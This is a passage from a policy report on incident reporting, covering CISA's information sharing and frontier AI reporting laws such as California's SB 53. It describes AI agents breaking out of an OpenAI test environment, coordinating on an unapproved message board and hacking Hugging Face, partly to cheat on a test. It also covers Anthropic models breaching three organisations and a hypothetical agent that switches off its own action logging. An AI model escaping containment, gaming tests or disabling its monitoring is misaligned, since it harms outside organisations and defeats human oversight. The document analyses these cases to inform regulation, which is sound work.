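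Since 2025 the agency has lost about a third of its workforce, as described earlier, and replaced only part of it. Stern resigned in December 2025 rather than accept a transfer to the federal disaster agency in Boston, according to Patel, in *CISA's Ransomware Early Warning Program Lost Its Architect*. Patel also puts CISA's vacancy rate at 40%, but that figure comes from a law firm's blog post and needs better confirmation. In September 2025 the agency's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, complained of "incomplete reporting" about its future and said that sharing threat intelligence remained a priority (Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Leader Prioritizes Threat Information Sharing* (2025)).

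The ransomware warnings may already have slowed before Stern left. CISA averaged 178 a month in 2024, but the rise from 3,368 to 4,300 by early August 2025 is only about 130 a month. The comparison is rough because the later total is rounded and may have been out of date when Stern gave it. Any slowdown may also have happened because gangs were less active or researchers sent fewer tips.

The government also closed two of the places where it discussed such problems with industry. For nearly two decades, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council had let officials and infrastructure companies exchange information outside the federal rules that normally open advisory meetings to the public. The Department of Homeland Security cancelled it in March 2025, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*. The Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure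 (ANCHOR-CI) replaced it on 1 July 2026. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) notes that this left more than a year with no formal framework for collaboration on infrastructure security.

ANCHOR-CI consists of sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils that advise the department through CISA's director, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). It will initially run for two years, and the department can extend it (The HIPAA Journal's *ANCHOR-CI Framework Strengthens Partnerships and Information Sharing to Secure Critical Infrastructure*). A council of water utilities could tell CISA that its alerts arrive too late or leave out the product name, but because the councils meet to give advice, they can't answer a utility whose pumps have just stopped.

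The other closure was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Trump administration dissolved in January 2025. Created in 2022, the board studied major incidents and published the lessons. Its best-known report, from 2024, covered a breach at Microsoft. CIRCIA requires CISA to review significant incidents and share what it learns, which could fill part of the gap. However, CISA would sometimes have to judge whether its own warnings had been good enough, and an outside board is better placed to do that.

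### Does feedback buy better reports?

Feedback could plausibly improve later reports. If a utility gets a helpful call within a day, it learns that somebody reads the reports, and its engineers may put more into the next one. A company that expects no reply may leave the report to its lawyers.

The most direct support for giving feedback comes from the ransomware programme, in which CISA tells researchers, in anonymised form, what came of their tips. Stern listed this feedback among the reasons researchers keep sending tips. But he was speaking for the programme, and he also mentioned altruism and CISA's respect for limits on sharing. Researchers also differ from victims because they have no breach to be embarrassed about and are unlikely to be sued.

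Poor indicators may have contributed to the decline in AIS participation, but nobody seems to have asked the organisations that left why they did so. Participants complained about the quality of the indicators, and many of them then left. The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well, because inspectors had found the same problems in 2017 and 2018, and participation kept growing until 2020. The inspectors blamed the later decline partly on CISA's failure to recruit, and the largest supplier left over security concerns.

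Complaints about another CISA partnership with industry are more relevant. In 2024, according to The Record, participants said that it was slow to act on their tips and had too few technical experts, and an advisory committee called for changes. The complaints show that companies notice when an agency is slow to act on what they send, but not that they send less as a result.

So the claim remains unproven, but a basic reply would take so little staff time that it would be worth sending even so. The agency could confirm receipt, name a person to call, and say whether it has seen the same method elsewhere. At 15 minutes each, answering the roughly 26,000 reports a year expected under CIRCIA would take 6,500 hours, or about four full-time staff. Working out whether two attacks are connected takes longer, but CISA has to do that anyway. The reply would need careful wording, because "we have not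 seen this before" might mean that the attack is new, or only that other victims haven't reported it.

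## What must frontier AI developers report, and did the 2026 incidents qualify?

Frontier developers have had to report some incidents to California since January 2026. That July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI may not have had to report this, though most people would probably expect a reporting law to cover it.

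### The laws and the bill

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025. Its reporting duty applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Some of its other duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and requires the provider to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines measured in days.

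US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would create a federal reporting duty and override state reporting duties.

| | SB 53 (California) | AI Act and code (EU) | FRONTIER bill (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force since August 2025 | Not law |
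| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident |
| Must harm have occurred? | Yes, unless a model deceived its developer | Yes, but the code counts a serious cybersecurity breach as harm | For only one of four kinds of incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
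| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Department of Commerce |
| Secrecy | Exempt from the state's public records law | Officials must protect confidential information | Confidential channel |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $10 million per violation of an emergency order |

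New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar to California's law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report.

In September, no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026), and in mid-November Newsom was still complaining about the lack of federal AI rules. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

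### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident decides almost everything about the duty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, lists four kinds:

- **Interference with model weights.** Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or copies them without permission, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
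- **Catastrophic harm.** Harm results when a catastrophic risk materialises.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- **Deception.** A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

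The headings for model weights and loss of control cover only incidents in which somebody was hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, the theft would not be reportable under the first of these headings until it led to an injury, which might be years later.

Catastrophic harm does not separately require death or injury, but it depends on the narrow definition of a catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committed a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded its developer's or user's control. A fall in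 a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Deception is the only category of reportable incident that does not require harm. CalMatters omits it, describing the law as covering only deaths, injuries and the "materialization of a catastrophic risk".

According to the committee, the bill's sponsors narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm in order to answer opponents, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Requiring harm first fits badly with the law's stated purpose, because a report filed after somebody has died comes late for a government trying to respond to a danger. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that timely reports let the government respond when models develop capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public".

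The drafting also weakens the 24-hour deadline. Under the reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer must alert an authority within 24 hours if it discovers that a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and interferes with a hospital's equipment, putting patients in imminent danger but injuring nobody so far. Unless the model also deceived its developer, the event is not yet a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour duty does not apply.

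### What a report must contain

California asks for very little. The Office of Emergency Services must set up a reporting mechanism that includes four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

The last item is useful because a company may run its most capable models only internally, where no customer could notice a problem. But none of the items requires the developer to name the model, the outside systems it reached or the safeguard that failed. A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report, whereas CIRCIA and DORA require updates.

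Signatories of the EU code must describe the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. They must also explain the root cause, including any safeguard that failed, and report related patterns such as near misses. An official could use these details to compare two developers' failures, but would have to ask the developers for more information if their reports contained only California's four items.

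The office might also learn of an incident in two other ways under SB 53. Large developers must send it confidential summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. Members of the public can also use the incident mechanism, so a company attacked by an AI agent can file a report itself. The office "may" review reports from the public, but it must review those from developers.

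The reporting section doesn't limit how reports can be used or exclude them from evidence. The state's Attorney General, who enforces the law, can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. A developer therefore has to assume its report could help the state build a case against it.

### The Hugging Face attack

The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it and said so publicly the next day.

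OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype it did not plan to release. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they gained it and obtained information from Hugging Face that could help them cheat on the test (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

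The attack was clearly a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but not under SB 53, because nobody is known to have been injured. It also fails the test for catastrophic harm, since no one has reported damage close to $1 billion. The remaining test is deception, and whether the attack meets it depends on three phrases.

The first is "deceptive techniques". Breaking through a barrier is not the same as deceiving the person who built it. The unapproved message board is better evidence of deception, since the agents used it to coordinate in a way that OpenAI's isolation was meant to prevent. The evidence would be stronger if they had also tried to hide what they were doing from OpenAI's monitoring.

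The exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" does not seem to apply. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, but it wanted the agents to attack the targets it had set, not the barriers confining them to the test environment. Its lawyers could still argue that a hacking test invites a model to get around obstacles.

The last condition is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". It is alarming that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack no human had ordered, and the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the routes to catastrophe. But breaking into one technology company doesn't show that the same agents could cause $1 billion in damage or hurt more than 50 people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI described the attack as a "warning shot", which would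 weaken any argument by the company that the risk had not increased.

One could reasonably argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The developer makes that judgement first, much as a listed company decides for itself whether a breach is material.

If the attack qualified, OpenAI had 15 days from 20 July, so its report was due on 4 August. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July. OpenAI's public statement came before both dates, so the choice of deadline made little difference here. The delay came from working out that the agents were OpenAI's own, which took a week from the end of the attack and four days from the victim's disclosure. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If that is right, SB 53 gives a developer more time to report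 when it monitors its models badly, because the deadline runs from discovery.

The EU code fits the case better. It gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI's deadline would have been 25 July. Whether the duty covers a test of an unreleased prototype is less clear, although one of the models in the attack was already public.

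### Anthropic's three intrusions

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model) had broken into three real organisations during security tests. The intrusions went back to April, and malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

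Anthropic said it had misconfigured the tests in these cases, but CalMatters groups them with OpenAI's and describes the agents as having broken away from their test environments. If a company tells a model to attack a practice target and accidentally connects it to a real one, the model may have followed its instructions without bypassing any controls. The deception heading is therefore a poor fit, and it is also unclear whether Anthropic lost control of the models or only of the test.

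| Definition | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: interference with weights | No known injury | No known injury |
| SB 53: catastrophic harm | Far below the threshold | Far below the threshold |
| SB 53: loss of control | No known injury | No known injury |
| SB 53: deception | Arguable | Probably not |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | Probably |
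| FRONTIER bill: loss of control | Probably | Arguable |

Under the FRONTIER bill, loss of control is reportable even if it injures no one, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its case within 72 hours. Whether Anthropic would have had to report its case depends on what "control" means, which is also unsettled in California because SB 53 doesn't define it.

There appears to be no public record of an SB 53 report on either case, but the secrecy rules mean that one could exist. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised, aggregated information each year about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers and both incidents are so well known, readers may be able to work out from the first edition whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported. A total of zero would mean that the office had reviewed no report of either incident.

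Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of "80 known incidents", and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* mentions attacks by AI agents on governments and banks. If an agent copied 10,000 patients' records from a government health service but nobody was physically hurt, the incident would not meet SB 53's tests for catastrophic harm or loss of control. In the EU it might count as a serious incident even without the code's wording on cyber breaches, because the AI Act's definition includes infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights.

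### The attempts to change SB 53

On 22 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A year earlier, it had warned Newsom about fragmented state regulation in a letter that did not mention SB 53 by name. According to Diario TI, its new proposals would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for signs that they might get round other organisations' security, and to strengthen their own security throughout development. Better monitoring would help a developer discover incidents sooner, but it would not by itself make those incidents reportable.

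California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. One change was to widen the definition of critical safety incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The order does not settle whether the attack on Hugging Face was already reportable, but Newsom probably would not have asked for this change if he thought the existing wording clearly covered it.

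The agency's report, published on 18 November, recommends widening incident reporting and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. It would also extend whistleblower protection to former employees and to contractors, whom the legislature had removed from SB 53. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists further proposals, including independent testing throughout a model's development and a state power to order an emergency shutdown.

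*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks before governments commit to stricter rules. It concludes that California will have to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. By that standard, SB 53's current definition of a reportable incident is poor, because the two best-known incidents of the law's first year may both have fallen outside it. One co-author has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the rules.

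Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which concern how OpenAI tested its models rather than whether it reported the attack. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation under SB 53, though a court could count violations very differently.

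On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return on 7 December. If they run out of time, the task falls to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

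The wording will matter more than the deadline. Deleting "causing death or bodily injury" from the loss-of-control heading would probably bring in the Hugging Face attack, but a developer could still argue that a misconfigured test involved no loss of control. A definition based on the result would avoid that argument. It could cover any case in which a developer's model gains access to an outside organisation's systems without that organisation's permission, whether the model escaped, misunderstood its task or followed a bad instruction. Both companies' incidents would then qualify, and nobody would have to decide what the model intended. The theft of a model's weights would need its own amendment, because it can happen without the model doing anything.

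## Which of these lessons carry over to frontier AI?

A company that reports a cyberattack is usually its victim, but when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the developer's own models harmed another company. Lawmakers therefore can't simply copy a cyberattack reporting law for AI, although they face most of the same choices.

There are few AI reporting systems to learn from. Wei and Heim found that in November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

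Researchers have mostly looked to older industries. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They used seven dimensions: the system's goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, whether harm occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether the reporter stays anonymous, and what happens after a report. The comparison shows which designs are common and why, but not which would work best for AI. They didn't weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits.

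### How AI incidents differ from break-ins

Incident reports are less likely to flood the agency in frontier AI than under CIRCIA, where that fear strongly shaped the debate. CIRCIA would cover some 316,000 entities, while very few companies train models above California's threshold. If 20 developers each filed 50 reports a year, one analyst spending an hour on each would finish all 1,000 in about seven months. If each report took a full day, five analysts could keep up.

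But one developer alone can produce a flood of reports. Suppose its agents carry out a million tasks a day and get round a safeguard in one of every 100,000. There would be ten events a day, or 3,650 a year, perhaps all with the same cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which reviews existing definitions, monitoring practices and report templates, lists how to count repeated failures among the unsolved questions. The simplest answer is to require one report per cause, with a running count and an update if the count rises sharply.

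The developer also holds nearly all the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that developers have complete documentation of their systems, the access needed to diagnose a fault, and knowledge of the tools they gave the system. Hugging Face could see an intruder on its servers, but OpenAI had the records of its agents' instructions.

Developers see less of what happens after release. A study that Sidhu and colleagues cite found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the failures it examined in cloud services for generative AI. Companies that build products on a model resemble the customers of a breached cloud host, because they see the harm while the developer can find the cause. As with supplier breaches, both the company and the developer should therefore report, and the second report should include the first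 one's reference number.

### Harm or loss of control as the trigger

The test of whether an incident is material to investors does not carry over to AI, because a model's escape may endanger many people while costing its developer almost nothing. CIRCIA's proposed test is also a poor fit, because it concerns damage to the reporting company's own systems and operations.

Most AI laws have chosen harm to people or property as the main trigger, which keeps reports few and comparable. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a review of research and historical cases that Governor Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms. They warn that overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes buried the useful reports. They expect the agency to widen the criteria as it learns, and note that California's data breach law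 has expanded this way through several amendments.

Requiring reports only after harm is reasonable if small harms usually come before large ones. But the first serious harm from a model that can attack computer systems or help make a weapon might be a large one. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, where companies and laboratories must report failed safeguards even if nobody is hurt. In 2024, for example, an American nuclear utility had to report that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

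Ortega proposes that each developer define its own incidents in advance. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it. Suppose a developer claims that nobody can talk its model out of its safeguards, then finds that a criminal has done so to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity company. The developer would have to report this because its claim has failed, even if no employee has opened the emails.

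This gives staff something definite to check an event against, but it also gives the developer a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that a government agency could prevent this by reviewing each case before release. A bigger problem is that the proposal covers only models released to the public, while OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Ortega mentions that developers could also write such cases for internal use, which looks necessary after 2026.

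"Loss of control" needs a definition that leaves little room for argument. Wei and Heim report that when the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers gave confusing answers and denied that the defects concerned safety. One later recalled vehicles for the defects the regulator had identified.

The lesson about combining observable facts with judgement therefore carries over, but the facts are different. Minutes of outage are of little use for judging a model. A rule could instead require developers to report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, or defeats a control that the developer relies on to contain or monitor it. The second criterion adapts the test proposed to NERC's drafters for the electricity grid, and it works only if the controls are listed. The developer could write the list, as in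 Ortega's scheme, with a minimum set by the agency. A more general clause would still have to cover dangers that nobody had listed.

Starting with a narrow definition makes sense only if it is easy to widen later. California put its definition in the statute, so changing it takes a new law, and even NERC's standard has been slow to change. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators let the agency expand the criteria itself.

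### Should developers have to report near misses?

Proposals differ most on whether to require reports of events that hurt nobody. In 2024, Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued for a hybrid system in which companies must report incidents and researchers, journalists and citizens can report them voluntarily. According to Sidhu and colleagues, they went further in 2025 and called for mandatory reporting of all AI incidents, however minor, and of near misses. One argument for such broad reporting is that harms that look trivial individually can be serious in total. Bommasani and colleagues also want a hybrid system, but with a narrow reporting duty for developers and voluntary reports from users.

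Others would rely more on voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems in other industries tend to be voluntary, but they doubt that aviation's system, the usual template, would suit AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information about their models. Labour unions, which help run some aviation schemes, hardly exist in the AI industry. And if AI developers were as close to their regulator as airlines are to theirs, the regulator might end up serving the companies it oversees.

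These doubts strengthen the case for a reporting duty, and much of the case against one does not apply when there are so few developers. The earlier conclusion about intrusions that get past a defence without doing damage therefore applies more strongly to AI. A developer should have to report a near miss in which a model defeats a listed control. It could report weaker signs voluntarily, such as a model that discusses escaping during a test but does not attempt it.

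Reports from outsiders are worth collecting even if they are few. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, in which most reports came from one central system. Air traffic staff contributed only 7% of the reports, but they added details to another 7% that others had already filed. A user who notices a chatbot giving dangerous advice might likewise add details to a developer's report.

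Bommasani and colleagues also suggest exempting developers from some mandatory reporting if they test a model thoroughly before release and publish a summary. This would reward testing, but it would weaken reporting on problems that testing misses, where reports are most useful. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the California report, argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks depend on how people use a model and may become apparent only after release.

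### Deadlines and the content of reports

The practice of requiring a short first notice followed by updates carries over to frontier AI almost unchanged. Ortega's 24-hour deadline matches the one US laboratories have for reporting an escaped organism. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours, depending on the severity of the event.

The reason for haste is somewhat different, though, because a developer can often shut down its own model, while a cyber victim can't stop its attacker from moving on to other companies. In the earlier model of warnings, a shutdown ends the campaign on the day of discovery, so a report on day 1 prevents no more attacks than one on day 3. Speed still matters if agents are running on outside machines, if a thief has copied the model's weights, or if the developer has released the weights publicly, since nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A law could set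 a deadline of 24 hours for these cases and 72 hours for the rest.

Standard codes carry over less well. Cybersecurity analysts can name an attacker's technique from MITRE ATT&CK, but AI has no equally settled vocabulary. Sidhu and colleagues found some schemes that classify incidents by cause and others by harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, hosts several schemes but hasn't applied any of them to all its entries. A scheme based on today's technology may also become outdated. Most incidents today would fall under "other" in a scheme written before the current type of language model existed.

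With about a thousand reports a year, however, officials can read ordinary prose. The first notice should state the model and version, the tools and permissions it had, the control that failed, and whether any copy is still running. Causes can be reported later. Under the EU's draft template for high-risk systems, the first report covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final report gives the definite root cause.

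A reporting law for AI should require developers to keep an agent's instructions and a record of its actions from the moment they suspect an incident, subject to limits on users' private data. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent's failure into three groups: features of the system, such as its training data; its circumstances, such as misleading instructions in a document it reads; and errors of reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. Investigators need these logs to tell the three apart. Running the agent again may not help, because it may behave differently the second time.

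### What an agency can send back

The lesson about feedback carries over only in altered form, because an AI developer can't block "deception" the way a bank can block a criminal's server within minutes of receiving its address.

The nearest equivalent to an indicator of compromise is probably a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues note that jailbreaks written for one model often work on others, so one developer's report could help its competitors protect their models. But a filter that blocks a jailbreak's exact wording will miss a paraphrase. Wei and Heim also write that developers may find a safety failure in a model harder to fix than an ordinary security flaw.

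An agency could send developers a test instead. In Ortega's worked example, officials study how a criminal got past a model's filter, create new tasks that exploit the same weakness, and require developers to run them before releasing future models. A test shows each developer whether its model has the problem, which a general warning cannot do. Writing a test takes more skill than forwarding an address, and officials would have to update it as models change.

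Some details are too dangerous to share widely. If a model helped somebody plan a biological attack, the incident report might contain the model's instructions. Even the details of a jailbreak could help criminals until developers had fixed the weakness. Wei and Heim distinguish between information about security flaws, and perhaps misuse, which is risky to share, and information about safety hazards, which others need to learn from. One incident can involve both kinds. For example, officials could tell every developer that agents had found passwords in log files, but give the exact sequence of commands only to those that needed it. Lawmakers might also have to clarify how antitrust rules apply when competitors exchange such information.

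### Secrecy when everybody knows the companies

Exempting a first notice from public records requests carries over to frontier AI, because the developer may not yet have fixed the reported weakness. California already does this, and may remove parts of a report before legislators and the governor see it, according to CalMatters (2025).

Anonymity carries over badly because so few companies develop frontier AI. If only eight companies train the largest models and three of them test agents on hacking, a summary about a hacking test must be about one of those three, and journalists may already know which one had trouble that month. California's annual summaries will therefore have to be very vague or will sometimes identify the developer.

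Publishing the developer's name after a fixed delay, without details that would help an attacker, would be more honest. The public also has a stronger claim to know than in most cyber cases, since a model's failure can injure people who never dealt with its developer. But developers will write more guardedly if they know their names will appear. If a model has entered an outside organisation's systems, the developer should tell that organisation directly, as a supplier must tell its customers under NIS2, and should do so immediately.

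### Shields for a company that caused the harm

Cyber reporting laws protect the company that reports an incident partly because it is the victim of a crime. That reason applies to an AI developer if a foreign spy steals its model, but it is much weaker if the developer's AI agents hack a hospital. The difference is one of degree, because a company that left a server unpatched is also partly to blame for its customers' losses.

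The other argument for protection is that people report more when they don't fear punishment. Wei and Heim found that systems in other industries rarely combine learning with accountability, because the two aims require opposite designs. A voluntary system that sends reports straight to a regulator will fail if companies expect fines. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that many people fail to report adverse vaccine reactions even where the law requires it. They conclude that reporting works best when the reporter also wants the problem solved or gets some protection.

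However, Kesari (2023), which Wei and Heim cite, found that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Companies may have become more careful because an enforcer would read the reports. If so, a shield that removed this pressure might make AI developers less careful.

Protection should therefore depend on what happened. A developer that promptly reports a near miss, or the theft of its model, could get a limit like CIRCIA's on how the report can be used. If its model has harmed outsiders, regulators and courts should be able to use the report. Developers would then have a reason to describe harmful incidents as near misses, so the protection should end if the description turns out to be false.

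The lesson that detection matters more than the size of the fine applies even more strongly to frontier AI. In the earlier example of a concealed breach, the chance of exposure was about 27%, which made reporting cheaper than concealment. Part of that chance came from customers and attackers who might reveal the breach. A near miss inside an AI laboratory involves neither, so the chance falls to about 19% and, with the same costs and fine, concealment becomes cheaper. If inspecting the developer's logs doubled the regulator's own chance of discovery from 10% to 20%, the total would rise to about 28%. The figures are invented, but they show why protecting employees who speak up and giving officials access to records may achieve more than a higher fine.

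### Who should receive the reports, and may they investigate?

California's emergency office can take calls at night and alert hospitals or power companies, but it has no particular reason to employ people who understand language models. The EU has companies report to a regulator, which can order changes. Mandatory company reports in the nine industries usually go to regulators too, although Wei and Heim warn that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make its own work look bad. Companies tend to trust a technical body that can't punish them, but they can also ignore its advice.

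Cybersecurity's partial answer is to send the technical account to one body and a short notice to the regulator. The same split would work for frontier AI, with the emergency office as a third recipient when people are in danger. There are so few developers that running separate channels would be manageable, but somebody would still have to decide which reports each body sees. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident information among the choices California faces in implementing its law.

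CIRCIA's limited powers of inquiry do not carry over to frontier AI. When criminals exploit the same software at 50 companies, CISA can compare 50 accounts, but an AI agency may have only one, written by the company whose model failed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify whether developers comply and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

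Ortega would let an agency read the developer's logs, query the model and examine some of its internal workings. The agency could then order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. He compares this with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which placed resident inspectors at every plant after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and the FAA writes the rules. Separating these jobs suits AI better, because engineers may speak more freely to an investigator who can't fine their employer.

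Broad access increases the risk of theft, because each official who can examine a model gives spies another way they might steal it. Ortega also leaves open whether the government would have enough technical skill. The investigator should therefore work on the developer's premises where possible, and only after a report or a credible tip. It also needs a legal basis that a new administration can't easily remove, as the abolition of the Cyber Safety Review Board shows.

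### One near miss under two regimes

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model as an agent and has told it to speed up some software on an isolated machine. The agent finds a password in an old log file, uses it to enter the company's internal network, and switches off the program that records its actions. It reaches a server with internet access but sends nothing out. After 40 minutes, an engineer notices the gap in the records and shuts the agent down.

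**In a regime copied from CIRCIA**, the company's lawyers would first ask whether anyone had acted "without lawful authority". The company started the agent itself, on its own machines, and CISA's proposal exempts incidents that someone causes in good faith at the owner's request. They would also doubt that 40 minutes on an internal server was a "substantial" loss. They would probably decide not to report.

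If the company did report, the form would have fields for the attacker's techniques and indicators of compromise. The company could enter the code for using a valid account, but it would have no hostile address to give. Other developers might learn only that an intruder had used a password.

**In an adapted regime**, the company must report by Friday afternoon because the agent has defeated two listed controls, the machine's isolation and the recording of the agent's actions. The company's first notice names both controls and confirms that no copy of the agent is running. The following week, a technical institute reads the surviving logs and finds that a widely used testing program had saved the password in a file by default. The institute tells other developers to search for similar files and sends them a test of whether an agent will switch off its own monitoring.

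| | Copied from CIRCIA | Adapted regime |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company report? | Probably not | Yes |
| Deadline | 72 hours, if reportable | 72 hours, or 24 if the agent had got out |
| Can the agency demand the logs? | By subpoena, if the company failed to report | Yes, after any report |
| Can a regulator fine the company over the near miss? | Not on the basis of the report alone | Not if the company reported promptly and truthfully |
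| What do other developers receive? | Anonymised indicators, if there are any | A warning and a test |
| What does the public learn? | Anonymised findings each quarter | The company's name and a short account after six months |

The adapted regime takes more work per report, because somebody has to read the logs and write the test. The example also favors the adapted regime, because the weakness was in a program that other developers used. If the company had written the program itself, the warning about passwords would have helped nobody else, though the test might still have been useful. If the engineer had not noticed the gap in the records, there would have been no report under either regime.
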